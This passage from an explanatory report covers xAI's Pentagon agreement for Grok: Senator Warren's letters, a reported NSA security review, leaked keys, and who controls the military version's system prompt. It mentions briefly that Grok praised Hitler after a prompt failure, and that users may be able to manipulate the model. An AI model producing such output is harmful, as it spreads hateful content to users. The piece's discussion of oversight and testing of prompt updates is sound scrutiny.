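On July 14, 2025, xAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, though the Pentagon might spend much less. KrebsOnSecurity reported the second leaked key the same day, and Grok had praised Hitler six days earlier. According to FedScoop, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office also made agreements with Anthropic and other developers that month.

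Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on September 10 with dozens of questions about the Pentagon's contract with xAI and requested answers by September 24. She also raised concerns about xAI's access to sensitive government data and about Musk benefiting from his time in government, according to her office's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025).

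By the following March, the Pentagon had reportedly agreed to let Grok into classified systems, and Warren (2026) wrote again. She cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the National Security Agency had conducted a classified review of Grok and found "particular security concerns" that other models didn't have. According to the same report, the Pentagon's head of responsible AI had circulated warnings about Grok and stepped down partly because safety had become an afterthought. Warren also cited a BBC report that hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations had turned up in Google searches in 2025.

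The NSA's finding is the most serious of these, but the review is secret, and the public knows of it only through the newspaper. The finding may concern how easily users can manipulate the model, which has little to do with how xAI manages its keys.

Warren asked for the agreement, details of the safeguards against leaks and cyberattacks, and an account of any testing the Pentagon had done. She did not mention the leaked keys or ask who could change the prompt of the military's version. House Democrats had asked in 2025 whether Musk could modify that prompt on his own.

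It isn't clear whether the Pentagon answered either of Warren's letters. In the second, she asked for a reply by March 30 and did not mention any response to the first. xAI's head of legal affairs did answer House members about the July failure, and blamed a bug.

### What government work requires

Government customers can demand more proof of security than the public gets. According to SpaceX, companies must meet cybersecurity standards to win new Pentagon contracts, with stricter requirements for more sensitive work. Some contracts also require security clearances for buildings and staff. A contractor that breaks the rules can face fines or lose its contracts. There is no public record of which standard xAI's systems have met.

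SpaceX, xAI's parent company, has a strong reason to comply. About a fifth of its 2025 revenue, roughly $3.7 billion, came from federal agencies, mostly for work unrelated to Grok. If a failure at xAI made SpaceX ineligible for federal contracts, it could lose many times the maximum value of the AI agreement.

Security clearances would not have done much to prevent the failures of 2025, because they screen for trustworthiness, and trustworthy people can still upload the wrong file by mistake. Elez already had access to sensitive government databases when he published the second key. Separate networks would help more. Classified systems are cut off from the public internet, so a stranger who found a key on GitHub could not send requests to a model there.

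A bad prompt is harder to keep out because it can arrive in an approved update. If xAI supplies the system prompt for the classified version, a mistake like the one in July could reach military users in the next software update. The Pentagon could prevent this by testing every update on its own questions before installing it and refusing prompt changes its staff had not read. Neither the Pentagon nor xAI has said publicly whether the agreement requires this.
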